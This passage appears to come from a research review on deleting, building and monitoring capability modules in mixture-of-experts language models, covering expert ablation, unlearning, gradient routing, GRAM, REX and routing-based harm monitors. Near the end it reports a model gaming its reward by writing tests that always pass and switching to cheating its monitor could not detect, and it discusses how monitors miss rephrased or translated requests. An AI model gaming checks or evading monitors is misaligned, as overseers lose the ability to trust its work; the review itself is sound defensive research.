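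The experiments reduced the influence of driver experts and domain experts without deleting them, by multiplying their routing scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, and measured accuracy in the same domain. Turning down the driver experts lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points on recognizing emotions in television dialogue, 5 to 9 points on school mathematics and at most 1 point on the MMLU exam. Turning down the domain experts lowered it by 6 to 7 points, 1 to 3 points and at most about 2 points on the same three tests, respectively.

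The model therefore depends on these experts, at least for emotions and mathematics. It is much less clear whether they are specialized. The score for finding domain experts uses only texts from that domain, so an expert that is active on every kind of text can score highly. Hu and colleagues picked the driver experts for their influence on predictions, so we would expect weakening them to change the answers. They report no control with random experts and no test of whether weakening the mathematics experts harms emotion recognition.

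The intervention is also imprecise. Multiplying a negative routing score by 0.8 raises it, so the procedure would strengthen any expert with a negative score that it was meant to weaken. Raising the routing scores of the domain experts also gives exactly the same mathematics results as raising those of the driver experts in all three models. Either the two groups contained the same experts or the table has a mistake.

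### Deleting a subject's neurons

For each of their nine groups of text, Zhou and colleagues ranked the expert neurons by importance, deleted the top 10% in every layer, and tested the model on matching tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The last two columns differ in the texts they used to find the neurons.

| Test | Original | Random 10% deleted | Top 10% on free-form texts deleted | Top 10% on multiple-choice texts deleted |
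|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 98.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.1% | 96.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 65.4% | 60.2% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Chinese exams (CEval) | 84.4% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 37.4% |
| Everyday reasoning (WinoGrande) | 75.1% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Across all six models, deleting a group's top neurons did more damage than deleting random neurons in 94 of 96 comparisons. Code and mathematics ability nearly disappeared in every model.

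But the random control matches only the number of neurons. By definition, the top 10% contribute the most to the layer's output, so deleting them removes far more of it than deleting a random 10%. A better control would be the top 10% for another subject. Zhou and colleagues had all nine sets, but they tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had deleted. We therefore don't know whether the model that lost its "code neurons" could still answer a medical question. Code is also one of the easily disrupted tests.

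The overlap between the sets suggests that deleting one group's neurons would also hurt performance on other subjects. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 12.5% of neurons for each group, only 19% to 25% of the neurons in a group's set appeared in no other set. At 6.25%, 28% to 40% did. Some of this overlap is between two formats of the same subject, but deleting the top 10% for one group would still remove many neurons that rank highly for other subjects.

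The effect of deleting neurons can also depend on the format of the text used to find them. On CEval, a multiple-choice exam, deleting the neurons found on free-form Chinese text lowered the score by only 8 points, while deleting those found on multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47. A developer who used one format to find and delete the neurons behind a dangerous capability could therefore leave much of it usable in another. For mathematics, however, deleting the neurons found with either format destroyed the capability.

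In Qwen1.5-MoE, deleting the "medical neurons" found on multiple-choice texts raised the PubMedQA score from 14.6% to 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the deletion changed that habit. A drop in score after a deletion can also reflect a change in answering habits rather than a loss of knowledge.

### Keeping only the experts one subject needs

Some developers delete experts to make a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They try to keep the model's ability in one subject and don't mind losing others, which is roughly the reverse of deleting a dangerous capability. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deleted half of the experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, choosing which to keep by several rules that relied mainly on coding data. The table gives the share of 164 Python problems that each model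 solved.

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Half with the largest average contribution | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Half with the most routing mass | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Half with the highest ratio of code use to general use | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Random half | 31.1% | 9.1% |

With the best rule for each model, the loss on these problems was too small to detect, though Qwen3.6 lost 4.5 points on a second set. General ability declined much more. In Qwen3.6, perplexity rose by 131% on general chat and by 2% on code. This is one half of a double dissociation, in which removing these experts harms performance on general text but has little effect on code.

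For a safety plan, deleting the experts most specific to code would have to make coding fail while everything else survives. Jha didn't test this, and the fourth row of the table makes that result seem less likely. Keeping the most code-specific experts ruined coding in Qwen3.6 because it removed general-purpose experts that every subject uses. Coding evidently relies on both specialized and shared experts, so no group of code specialists contains the whole ability.

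Jha also examined why Qwen3.6 failed more problems when it kept only a quarter of its experts. The original model's use of the deleted experts differed by about 1 percentage point of routing mass between the problems the smaller model failed and those it solved, and the difference could have been zero. If each failure came from deleting the particular experts a problem needed, the original model should have used the deleted experts more on the failed problems. On average, 49% to 60% of the original model's routing mass had gone to the deleted experts, yet the smaller model solved 78.7% of the Python problems.

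Perplexity can fail to show that a model has lost a capability. The Qwen3.6 model with a random half of its experts had better perplexity on code than the original (4.82 against 5.38) but solved 58 percentage points fewer problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it can miss errors that build up when the model writes its own. A test of whether a capability has survived should require the model to use it.

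### Why an ability can survive removal

Many parts of a model can be removed individually with little effect. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had selected for a token, in one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 8%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to lowering that probability by about 35%. These averages could hide large increases in loss on a few tokens, and a specific piece of dangerous knowledge may affect only a few tokens.

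Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. In three models, they ranked the experts active on a token by how often each is used, by its average routing weight or by the size of its output, then compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked. The damage did not reliably differ under any of these rankings. A control still needs to match usage, because this comparison covers only experts already active on the same token. An expert active on ten times as many tokens has ten times as many chances to affect the output.

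An expert can also influence an ability that doesn't depend on it. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B through the experts that usually process words about religion. This made religious words about seven times as likely as forcing tokens through random experts did. They then removed one such expert from one layer when the router had selected it naturally. The probability of religious words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a matched expert, and the confidence interval for this difference included zero.

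Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model may compensate for one missing expert. The forcing was also a much stronger intervention than the removal, since it changed 16 layers at once and gave the chosen experts about twice their natural weight, while the removal affected one expert in one layer. Removing a whole path of experts would be a fairer test.

Earlier research on attention layers, which move information between tokens, showed such compensation directly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Some late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the score of the leading answer also reduced it less.

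Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

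Self-repair can happen without a backup module. Before predicting a token, a language model rescales its final hidden state to a standard length. Removing a part often shortens the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. A small drop in performance after removing a part therefore doesn't prove that the part was unimportant or that another part contains a copy of it.

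### Locating a fact and editing it

Finding where a model recalls a fact may not reveal where to change it. Researchers had used causal tracing to infer which layers store a fact. The method corrupts the subject of a prompt, restores the original hidden states at one layer at a time, and records which layers bring back the correct answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the strength of the tracing signal at a layer predicted almost nothing about how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

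Later work suggests that the method used to locate a fact affects how well it can be removed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared components found by their effect on the output with components identified as looking up facts. Training only the lookup components removed facts more robustly across question formats and made them harder to relearn. Localization can therefore help, but a large effect in an ablation or tracing experiment isn't enough to show that a developer has found the right place to intervene.

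### How to tell whether a capability is gone

MoE models can appear to lose knowledge that their experts still contain. *SEUF* (2024) showed how this happens in machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. It found that ordinary unlearning methods shifted the relevant texts from the experts that had handled them toward others. The original experts then received few of these texts, so further training barely changed them. This happened even with frozen routers, because changing an expert in one layer changes the hidden states that later routers receive.

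*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can easily reduce performance on unwanted knowledge by changing the router, without erasing the knowledge. Unlearning also changed the routing of texts that the models were supposed to keep handling normally. On these texts, the overlap between the experts selected before and after unlearning was only 0.21 to 0.45. Zhu and colleagues restricted changes to the router so that training had to alter the experts, which raised the overlap to at least 0.94 and left less of the unwanted knowledge recoverable.

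One standard for successful unlearning is that the model should behave as if it had never trained on the unwanted data, which is more demanding than requiring a low test score. On a multiple-choice exam, such a model would score at chance. A score far below chance would suggest that the model has a problem with answering, or that it still recognizes the correct answers and avoids them. Tests of this standard should also cover different formats and languages, as well as tasks that require the model to use the knowledge over many steps.

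If the altered model regains the capability with much less training than a model that never had it would need, some of the capability probably survived the removal. Jha permanently deleted three quarters of the experts in Qwen3.6, then trained the remaining model for under three hours on 1,863 of the original model's answers, without changing the surviving experts. The deletion had raised perplexity on general chat from 5.2 to 30.9, and the training brought it down to 9.4, reversing about two thirds of the increase in loss. The share of Python problems solved rose from 78.7% to 84.1%.

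Part of this recovery may be new learning, since the training data included general text as well as code. Only a comparison with a model that never had the ability could separate new learning from what the deletion left behind. Developers would also need to check that closely related harmless abilities survive. If a deletion removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous part of virology along with most of its knowledge of biology, it meets the standard for removal, but the deleted part was not a module.

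None of the discovered-module removals described here has all of this evidence. Retraining a frontier model without the unwanted data would be far too expensive to repeat for every deletion. Developers would probably have to validate a removal method on smaller models, which they can afford to retrain for comparison, and then assume that the result holds for larger ones.

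## Building removable modules during training

A developer who controls training can build a removable module instead of searching for one afterwards. The developer can reserve some parameters for a capability, let texts about it update only those parameters, and delete them when training ends. These modules have passed stricter removal tests than any discovered module, but mostly in small models. A method for larger, already trained models leaves much of the knowledge in place.

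### Controlling which parameters a text updates

In ordinary training, a text can change any parameter that helps process it. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A mask value of 1 lets the text update the network as usual, while 0 blocks the update. The mask affects only the updates, so the whole network still helps predict the text.

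Suppose virology texts contain a feature that no other text has. A model's output for this feature is the sum of two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0, and the correct output is 10. Ordinary training gives both weights the same updates, so each ends at 5, and deleting *b* removes only half of what the model learned. If a mask blocks updates to *a*, then *b* reaches 10, and deleting it removes all of what the model learned about the feature.

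Suppose only half of the virology texts have a label, and labeled and unlabeled texts alternate. The labeled texts update only *b*, while the unlabeled ones update both weights. Since *b* gets twice as many updates, it ends at about 6.7 and *a* at about 3.3, so deleting *b* leaves a third of the output. A developer who filtered out the labeled texts instead would do worse, because the unlabeled half would still train the model to output the full 10.

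Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The removable part learns from labeled texts and then helps predict similar unlabeled ones, which leaves less error for the other parameters to correct. In one test, they sent the updates for the token "California" to a single entry of the hidden state. Afterwards, the tokens most aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had never applied to them.

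Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabeled texts. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what a small model had learned from stories about forests, and compared their method with a design that sent each story through one of two separate experts. That design removed nothing unless every forest story was labeled, because the unlabeled ones trained only the general expert.

In their largest test, they used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology texts by 1.69 nats, but it raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, so the neurons were not specific to virology. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 nats higher on hazardous biology texts and 0.03 nats higher on general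 web text than before the deletion.

In the comments on a forum post also titled *Gradient Routing*, a reader objected that the retraining on virology was much weaker than the repair on general text. The team then retrained on the model's ordinary data mixture instead, and the loss on hazardous biology stayed about 0.1 nats above its original value. The team also reported failing to make the method work on models that had already finished training.

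### Selective Gradient Masking

The original method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. This disturbed the gradients of earlier layers and still let labeled texts change some of the general parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) presented an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. For labeled texts, it computes every gradient as usual and then discards those for the general parameters. It also trains the general parameters to work without the removable ones.

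| Text | Removable part during prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target | On | Removable part only |
| Labeled as general | Off | General part only |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled.

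To measure how much Spanish leaked into the general parameters, they also trained ordinary models on the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) had no label, the model predicted Spanish after deletion about as well as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

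Languages are an easy case because they share few words. In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared the result with weak data filtering, which removed only biology articles, and strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

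At any level of general performance, Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more of the model's knowledge of neighboring sciences than the strict filter did, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

The researchers then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's hidden states on unwanted texts, this took 13 million biology tokens. It took 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or Selective Gradient Masking. The last figure is about two thirds of the biology in the original training data, so little of the knowledge can have survived in an easily restored form.

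Part of this resistance may arise because the model is slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance. The two recovered biology at similar rates in the later stages. The models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so all of these results concern prediction loss.

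### GRAM and several capabilities at once

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the approach to several capabilities in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small feed-forward blocks beside the main one in every layer, one for each capability. The developer, rather than a learned router, switches each module on or off for a whole deployment, so a model with four modules can serve 16 combinations of capabilities.

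Developers already want to offer different levels of access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. With GRAM, the public version would lack the relevant module.

During training, a batch of text from one of the special domains passes through the main block and the matching module. The module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). A batch of general text always trains the main block. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also active and learns from the batch, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are on.

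Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They record how the loss of an ordinary model falls during training, then find the step at which it reached the same loss as the model under test:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps it needs to reach its own final loss)

For example, if an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and a model without its virology module predicts virology as well as the ordinary model did at step 4,000, the ratio is 0.4. A good method has ratios near 1 for general text and the capabilities it keeps, and low ratios for those it removes.

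The table shows averages for small models trained on children's stories, where the "capabilities" were four story topics. The last column gives the ratio after retraining on 128 stories from each removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
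| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 after removal nearly matches the 0.78 scored by filtered models, which never saw the topic. These models are the right comparison because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens also appears in stories about other things. A ratio of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that the removal failed.

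Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and filtering again performed about equally well on general text, kept domains and removed domains. Filtering required five separate models and five times as much training.

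The test of whether removal lasted was to retrain each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from a removed domain for up to 200 passes and record the best result. Retraining reversed most of the damage MaxEnt had done, but GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed the three domains more thoroughly as the models grew. But the retraining test also became easier to pass, because the retraining sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. It was equal to about 22% of a domain's training tokens for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. The larger models' greater resistance to retraining therefore doesn't show that an attacker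 with more data would fail. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters also come from single runs.

When every text had a label, a simpler method that trains a model on general text only and then adds a small adapter for each domain did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when half of the labels were missing. In models with 400 million parameters, the average ratio for removed domains was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with adapters or filtering. However, Roland and colleagues had to make GRAM's modules much smaller to get this result.

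### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

Most developers would prefer not to train a new model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues presented REX, a method intended to move hazardous knowledge in a trained MoE model into new experts. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

REX first counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous and on general texts. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference in favor of hazardous texts, along with their router vectors, and weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. The model then trains on both kinds of text. Apart from the router, which both kinds update, hazardous texts update only the copies and general texts update only the original experts. The copies are also unavailable on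 general texts, so the model has to process those texts using only the original experts.

Two additional losses train the router. One trains it to give the copies a large share of the routing mass on hazardous texts and a very small share on general texts. The other keeps the copies' scores on general texts below the threshold for selection. The copies received 17% to 27% of the routing mass on hazardous biology before this training and 65% to 76% after it.

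Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the copies and apply a light version of RMU to suppress what remains. They can also reattach the copies to the cleaned model to serve authorized users.

WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The cleaned Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on its biology questions with the copies attached and 32.4% without the copies. On MMLU, a general exam, it scored 80.1% with the copies and 77.2% without. The table shows each step separately for all three models.

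| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After moving, copies attached | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, remainder cleaned | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleaned model with copies reattached | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

Without the cleanup, deleting the copies lowered scores far less than in the headline results. In Intern-S2, the score fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%, so the copies clearly matter, although random experts handle much less of the hazardous text. But most of the model's ability to answer these questions was outside the copies, and the cleanup had to suppress it.

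Jin and colleagues conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge, because the model scores high when they are reattached. However, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% without the copies before the cleanup, which changed only three early layers. Reattaching the copies may restore the score partly by routing hazardous tokens around the damaged experts in those layers, so that the model can again use knowledge stored elsewhere.

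### How well the removal lasts

Jin and colleagues next trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. They kept the copies attached during this training and deleted them again afterward. Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the best of the nine unlearning methods before this training, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Another baseline finished slightly lower, at 76.0%, but it had removed little to begin with. REX's effect lasted less well in Intern-S2, where the score returned to 55.0%.

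These figures apply to a developer who finishes training before releasing the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies to attach. When Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned models the same way without the copies, Qwen3.5 reached 63.0%, Intern-S2 64.6% and Gemma 4 55.7%. The first two scores are almost the same as before the cleanup. Ordinary training seems to have undone all the suppression and left only the effect of deleting the experts.

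The result is still better than RMU alone, which ended 16 points higher in all three models. But the instructions contained little or no biology, so this was not an attempt to restore the knowledge. An attacker would train the model on hazardous texts. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM were tested this way, but REX has not been.

The removal also affected harmless knowledge. REX removes something closer to general biology knowledge than to a narrow set of dangerous facts. Qwen3.5 originally scored 82.4% on MMLU, and the public version scored 5.2 points lower than the original and 2.9 points lower than the version with copies. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% of the loss from the original, and Qwen3.5's score on them fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. The same subjects accounted for 75% of Intern-S2's loss.

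### Why trained-in modules answer much of the geometric objection

Researchers who discover a module start with a pattern of activity and then guess its function. They may misname the function or draw a boundary through a continuous region. To build a module during training, a developer first chooses its parameters and function, then uses training designed to separate the module from the rest of the model. Deleting the module tests whether the training succeeded.

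Roland and colleagues also applied the strict standard for unlearning to GRAM, comparing it with models never trained on the removed texts. The two kinds of model performed similarly, even after retraining, and GRAM kept its performance in the other domains. Together, these results support calling GRAM's modules functional parts of the model rather than regions of its representation space. No one has run the same comparison for a discovered module in a large language model.

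GRAM's modules are on or off for every token, so a small change in a hidden state can't send a virology question to a different module, as it can with a router. REX depends on a router, but rewording a question can't bring back the copies once a developer has deleted them.

REX combines the two approaches. It chooses its starting experts by routing frequency, as a researcher looking for existing modules might. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, only the router and the original experts changed while REX was moving the knowledge, and the copies stayed the same. The copies became more distinct because the rest of the model changed, which may be why so much of the knowledge stayed outside them.

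Geometry still influences what a module built during training contains. Absorption probably works because unlabeled virology texts produce hidden states like those of the labeled ones, and so activate the same removable neurons. But harmless texts about cells or vaccines also produce similar hidden states, so the module can also absorb knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

### Labels can still give a module the wrong function

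Using labels to assign a function to a module works only to the extent that the labels separate that function from other features of the text. If every virology text in the training data is a research paper and every general text is a web page, a "virology module" may learn the style of research papers. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by including general research papers in the core data. But their virology papers came from a biomedical library and the general papers came from a different source, so the module may still have learned features of biomedical writing that have little to do with viruses.

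The tests of missing labels are also somewhat easier than real conditions. In the half-labeled GRAM experiment and the Spanish one, the unlabeled texts were much like the labeled ones. A real classifier will miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous methods described in unusual terms, and these may be the least likely to activate the module. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect because it used an ordinary classifier, but its subject was broad and easy to recognize.

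### Knowledge in the shared parts

Some knowledge will remain outside the module even with perfect labels. GRAM's attention layers and main blocks learn from half of the special batches because stricter isolation makes the model learn the special topics less well. In the experiments with children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often these shared parameters learned from the special topics. The compute ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones when the shared parameters never learned from them, and 0.89 and 1.04 when they always did. The developer therefore has to trade how well the model learns the special topics against how completely it forgets them after removal.

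REX doesn't change attention layers while moving knowledge, so any knowledge they contain stays there. The 2024 team had a related problem when it tried to separate handwritten digits into two halves of a small network. It needed a strong penalty to keep the halves separate, because training favors features that many digits share. Hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge in the same way, and Cloud and colleagues and Roland and colleagues accept that removing the hazardous knowledge may unavoidably damage the useful knowledge.

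Removing a module also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like filtered models, to remain vulnerable to someone who puts the missing knowledge into the prompt. A model without virology knowledge that still reasons well could work from a textbook in the prompt.

### Capabilities without a dataset

Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers don't have texts of their own, as virology and Lisp do. Turner (2024), in a talk also called *Gradient Routing*, gave the example of a model trained to help with machine learning research. It might learn to model human psychology because that helps it predict text, but there is no separate collection of psychology-modeling texts to route.

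A monitor can supply the labels for some unwanted behavior during training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, where the model wrote both a solution and the test that checked it. It could therefore earn the reward by cheating, for example by writing a test that always passes. The monitor could detect only this kind of cheating.

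When Ward and colleagues penalized the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model switched to a kind of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect and used it in about 26% of its attempts. In their own method, flagged attempts updated only a removable set of neurons, while unflagged attempts also updated a set that the model would keep. The monitor didn't affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to evade it. After they deleted the removable neurons, cheating fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When every attempt updated both sets, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the routing.

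This approach can build removable modules for behaviors as well as subjects, provided that a monitor can recognize enough examples of the behavior. Ward and colleagues also trained the permanent neurons on separate programming problems where cheating was impossible, but developers won't always have a safe substitute like this.

Planning is a harder case than either of these. A model would need planning to deceive its developers, but also to debug a program, prove a theorem or organize a trip. A developer could label particular plans as harmful and try to isolate the tendency to make them. But the model learns the ability to plan from a large share of all useful training data, so a module that captured this ability would contain much of what makes the model worth using.

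## Monitoring a model through its modules

A developer who can't isolate a capability can still try to detect its use. If one expert handled most questions about engineering pathogens, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the router selected that expert. Monitoring only requires that the module's activity separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Unlike removal, it can work even if the module contains only part of the capability or other abilities depend on it. Even an arbitrary region of hidden states would work if dangerous requests produced states inside it and few other requests did.

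### What router scores can add to hidden states

A router computes its scores *Ph* from the hidden state *h*, so the scores can't contain any information about the input that *h* lacks. For simple monitors, we can say something stronger. Suppose a monitor multiplies each expert's score by a weight and adds up the results. With the weights in a vector *a*, and *P*ᵀ as the matrix *P* with its rows and columns swapped:

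*a* · (*Ph*) = (*P*ᵀ*a*) · *h*

The right side is a linear probe on the hidden state, so every linear monitor of router scores is equivalent to such a probe. Many other probes can't be written as linear monitors of the scores, because most dimensions of the hidden state never affect them.

This argument applies to scores and hidden states at the same layer, but routing records from every layer could contain information that a probe at one layer misses. A probe also has thousands of weights to learn, so with only a few hundred labeled examples it may overfit more than a monitor with 32 inputs.

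Reading router scores instead of running a linear probe saves little computation. The model calculates the scores anyway, but a probe takes only about as much computation as scoring one more expert, and Kimi K3 already scores 896 in a layer. Reading the router saves much more storage. Recording which 16 experts a Kimi K3 layer selected for a token takes at most 14 bytes, while storing the hidden state at 16 bits per number takes about 14,000. A developer could keep routing records for every conversation and search them after an incident.

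### One expert reveals far less than all of them

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) showed that expert selections reveal much of the text that produced them. They tested only gpt-oss-20b, and their strongest results are for short passages with selections from every layer. Routing evidently contains plenty of information that a monitor could use. Stored routing records therefore need the same privacy protection as the conversations.

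However, this result depends on the whole pattern of selections, while the plan is to watch one expert or a few. If a router selects an expert for one token in eight, knowing whether that expert was selected provides at most 0.54 bits of information about a token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections in all 24 layers together carry up to 206 bits. A monitor that inferred what a text says from the full pattern would no longer rely on modules, and a developer who already has the text could give it to a classifier instead.

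The router's highest probabilities drop on shuffled or reversed text, so Wang and colleagues suggest using such drops as another signal that an input is unlike the training data. Their explanation is that training aligns the router with the hidden states of ordinary text, so unusual hidden states produce more even scores.

This is very different from detecting danger, because scrambling a text doesn't make it harmful. The router might be as confident on a fluent request for help with a pathogen as it is on ordinary text, and less confident on a harmless table of measurements. Low confidence could perhaps help catch attacks that add meaningless strings to a prompt, but that would need its own test.

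### Watching for the wrong thing

Suppose a "pathogen expert" really responds to formal writing about microbiology. A monitor based on it would raise an alarm when a student asks how vaccines work. It would also miss a dangerous request written as dialogue in a story or translated into Swahili, if the change in style or language sent the hidden states to other experts.

Some labels fail more completely. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes an OLMoE expert that responds to tokens following word beginnings such as "up", "off" and "We". Its extracts include an advertisement for an upholstered bed and a sentence about the Wehrmacht. An analyst who saw more extracts like the second might have labeled the expert "military" and built a monitor on that label.

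In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) directly tested whether routing separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In a small experiment with ten prompts of each kind, Mixtral spread its routing about equally widely for both groups. It took 176 of the model's 256 experts to cover 80% of the routing for the harmless prompts and 174 for the harmful ones. These totals don't rule out a useful signal, because the two groups could still use different sets of experts.

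Siddiky's comparison of individual experts is more relevant. Most experts were used about equally for both groups, but a few were used clearly more for one. This is weak evidence that a monitor would work, because Siddiky chose the threshold for a clear difference after looking at the data. With 256 experts and so few prompts, some experts would probably pass that threshold by chance or because the prompts covered different topics.

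Monitoring neurons instead of experts would give more detail, since Zhou and colleagues found that different subjects rely on different neurons, even within the same expert. A module trained into the model may be easier to monitor, since REX's added experts received most of the routing mass on hazardous biology. Even then, a text's subject doesn't show what the user intends to do with it.

### Most alarms would be false

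Even if a monitor is accurate, most of its alarms will be false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 49,995 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are correct, or about 0.18%. Detecting every harmful request would raise that share to 0.20%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

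A monitor like this could still serve as a fast filter that sends 5% of requests to a slower check. If the second check also detected 90% of harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones it received, 581 alarms would remain, of which 81 (14%) would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same hidden states, they would probably be wrong about many of the same requests, so the second check should use other evidence, such as the text of the whole conversation.

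### How probes and learned features handle new data

Direct comparisons would be the best evidence for whether to monitor a model with routing signals or linear probes, but the closest available evidence comes from tests of probes and learned features. Every linear monitor of router scores is equivalent to some probe, so the problems that probes have with new data may also affect module monitors.

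In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to distinguish harmful prompts from the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The table shows how often the probes flagged prompts from other datasets, for each set of harmful prompts used in training.

| Test prompts | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
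|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 12.4% to 20.8% | 4.8% to 11.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5% to 30.5% | 0.0% to 7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1% to 43.4% | 0.4% to 15.2% |

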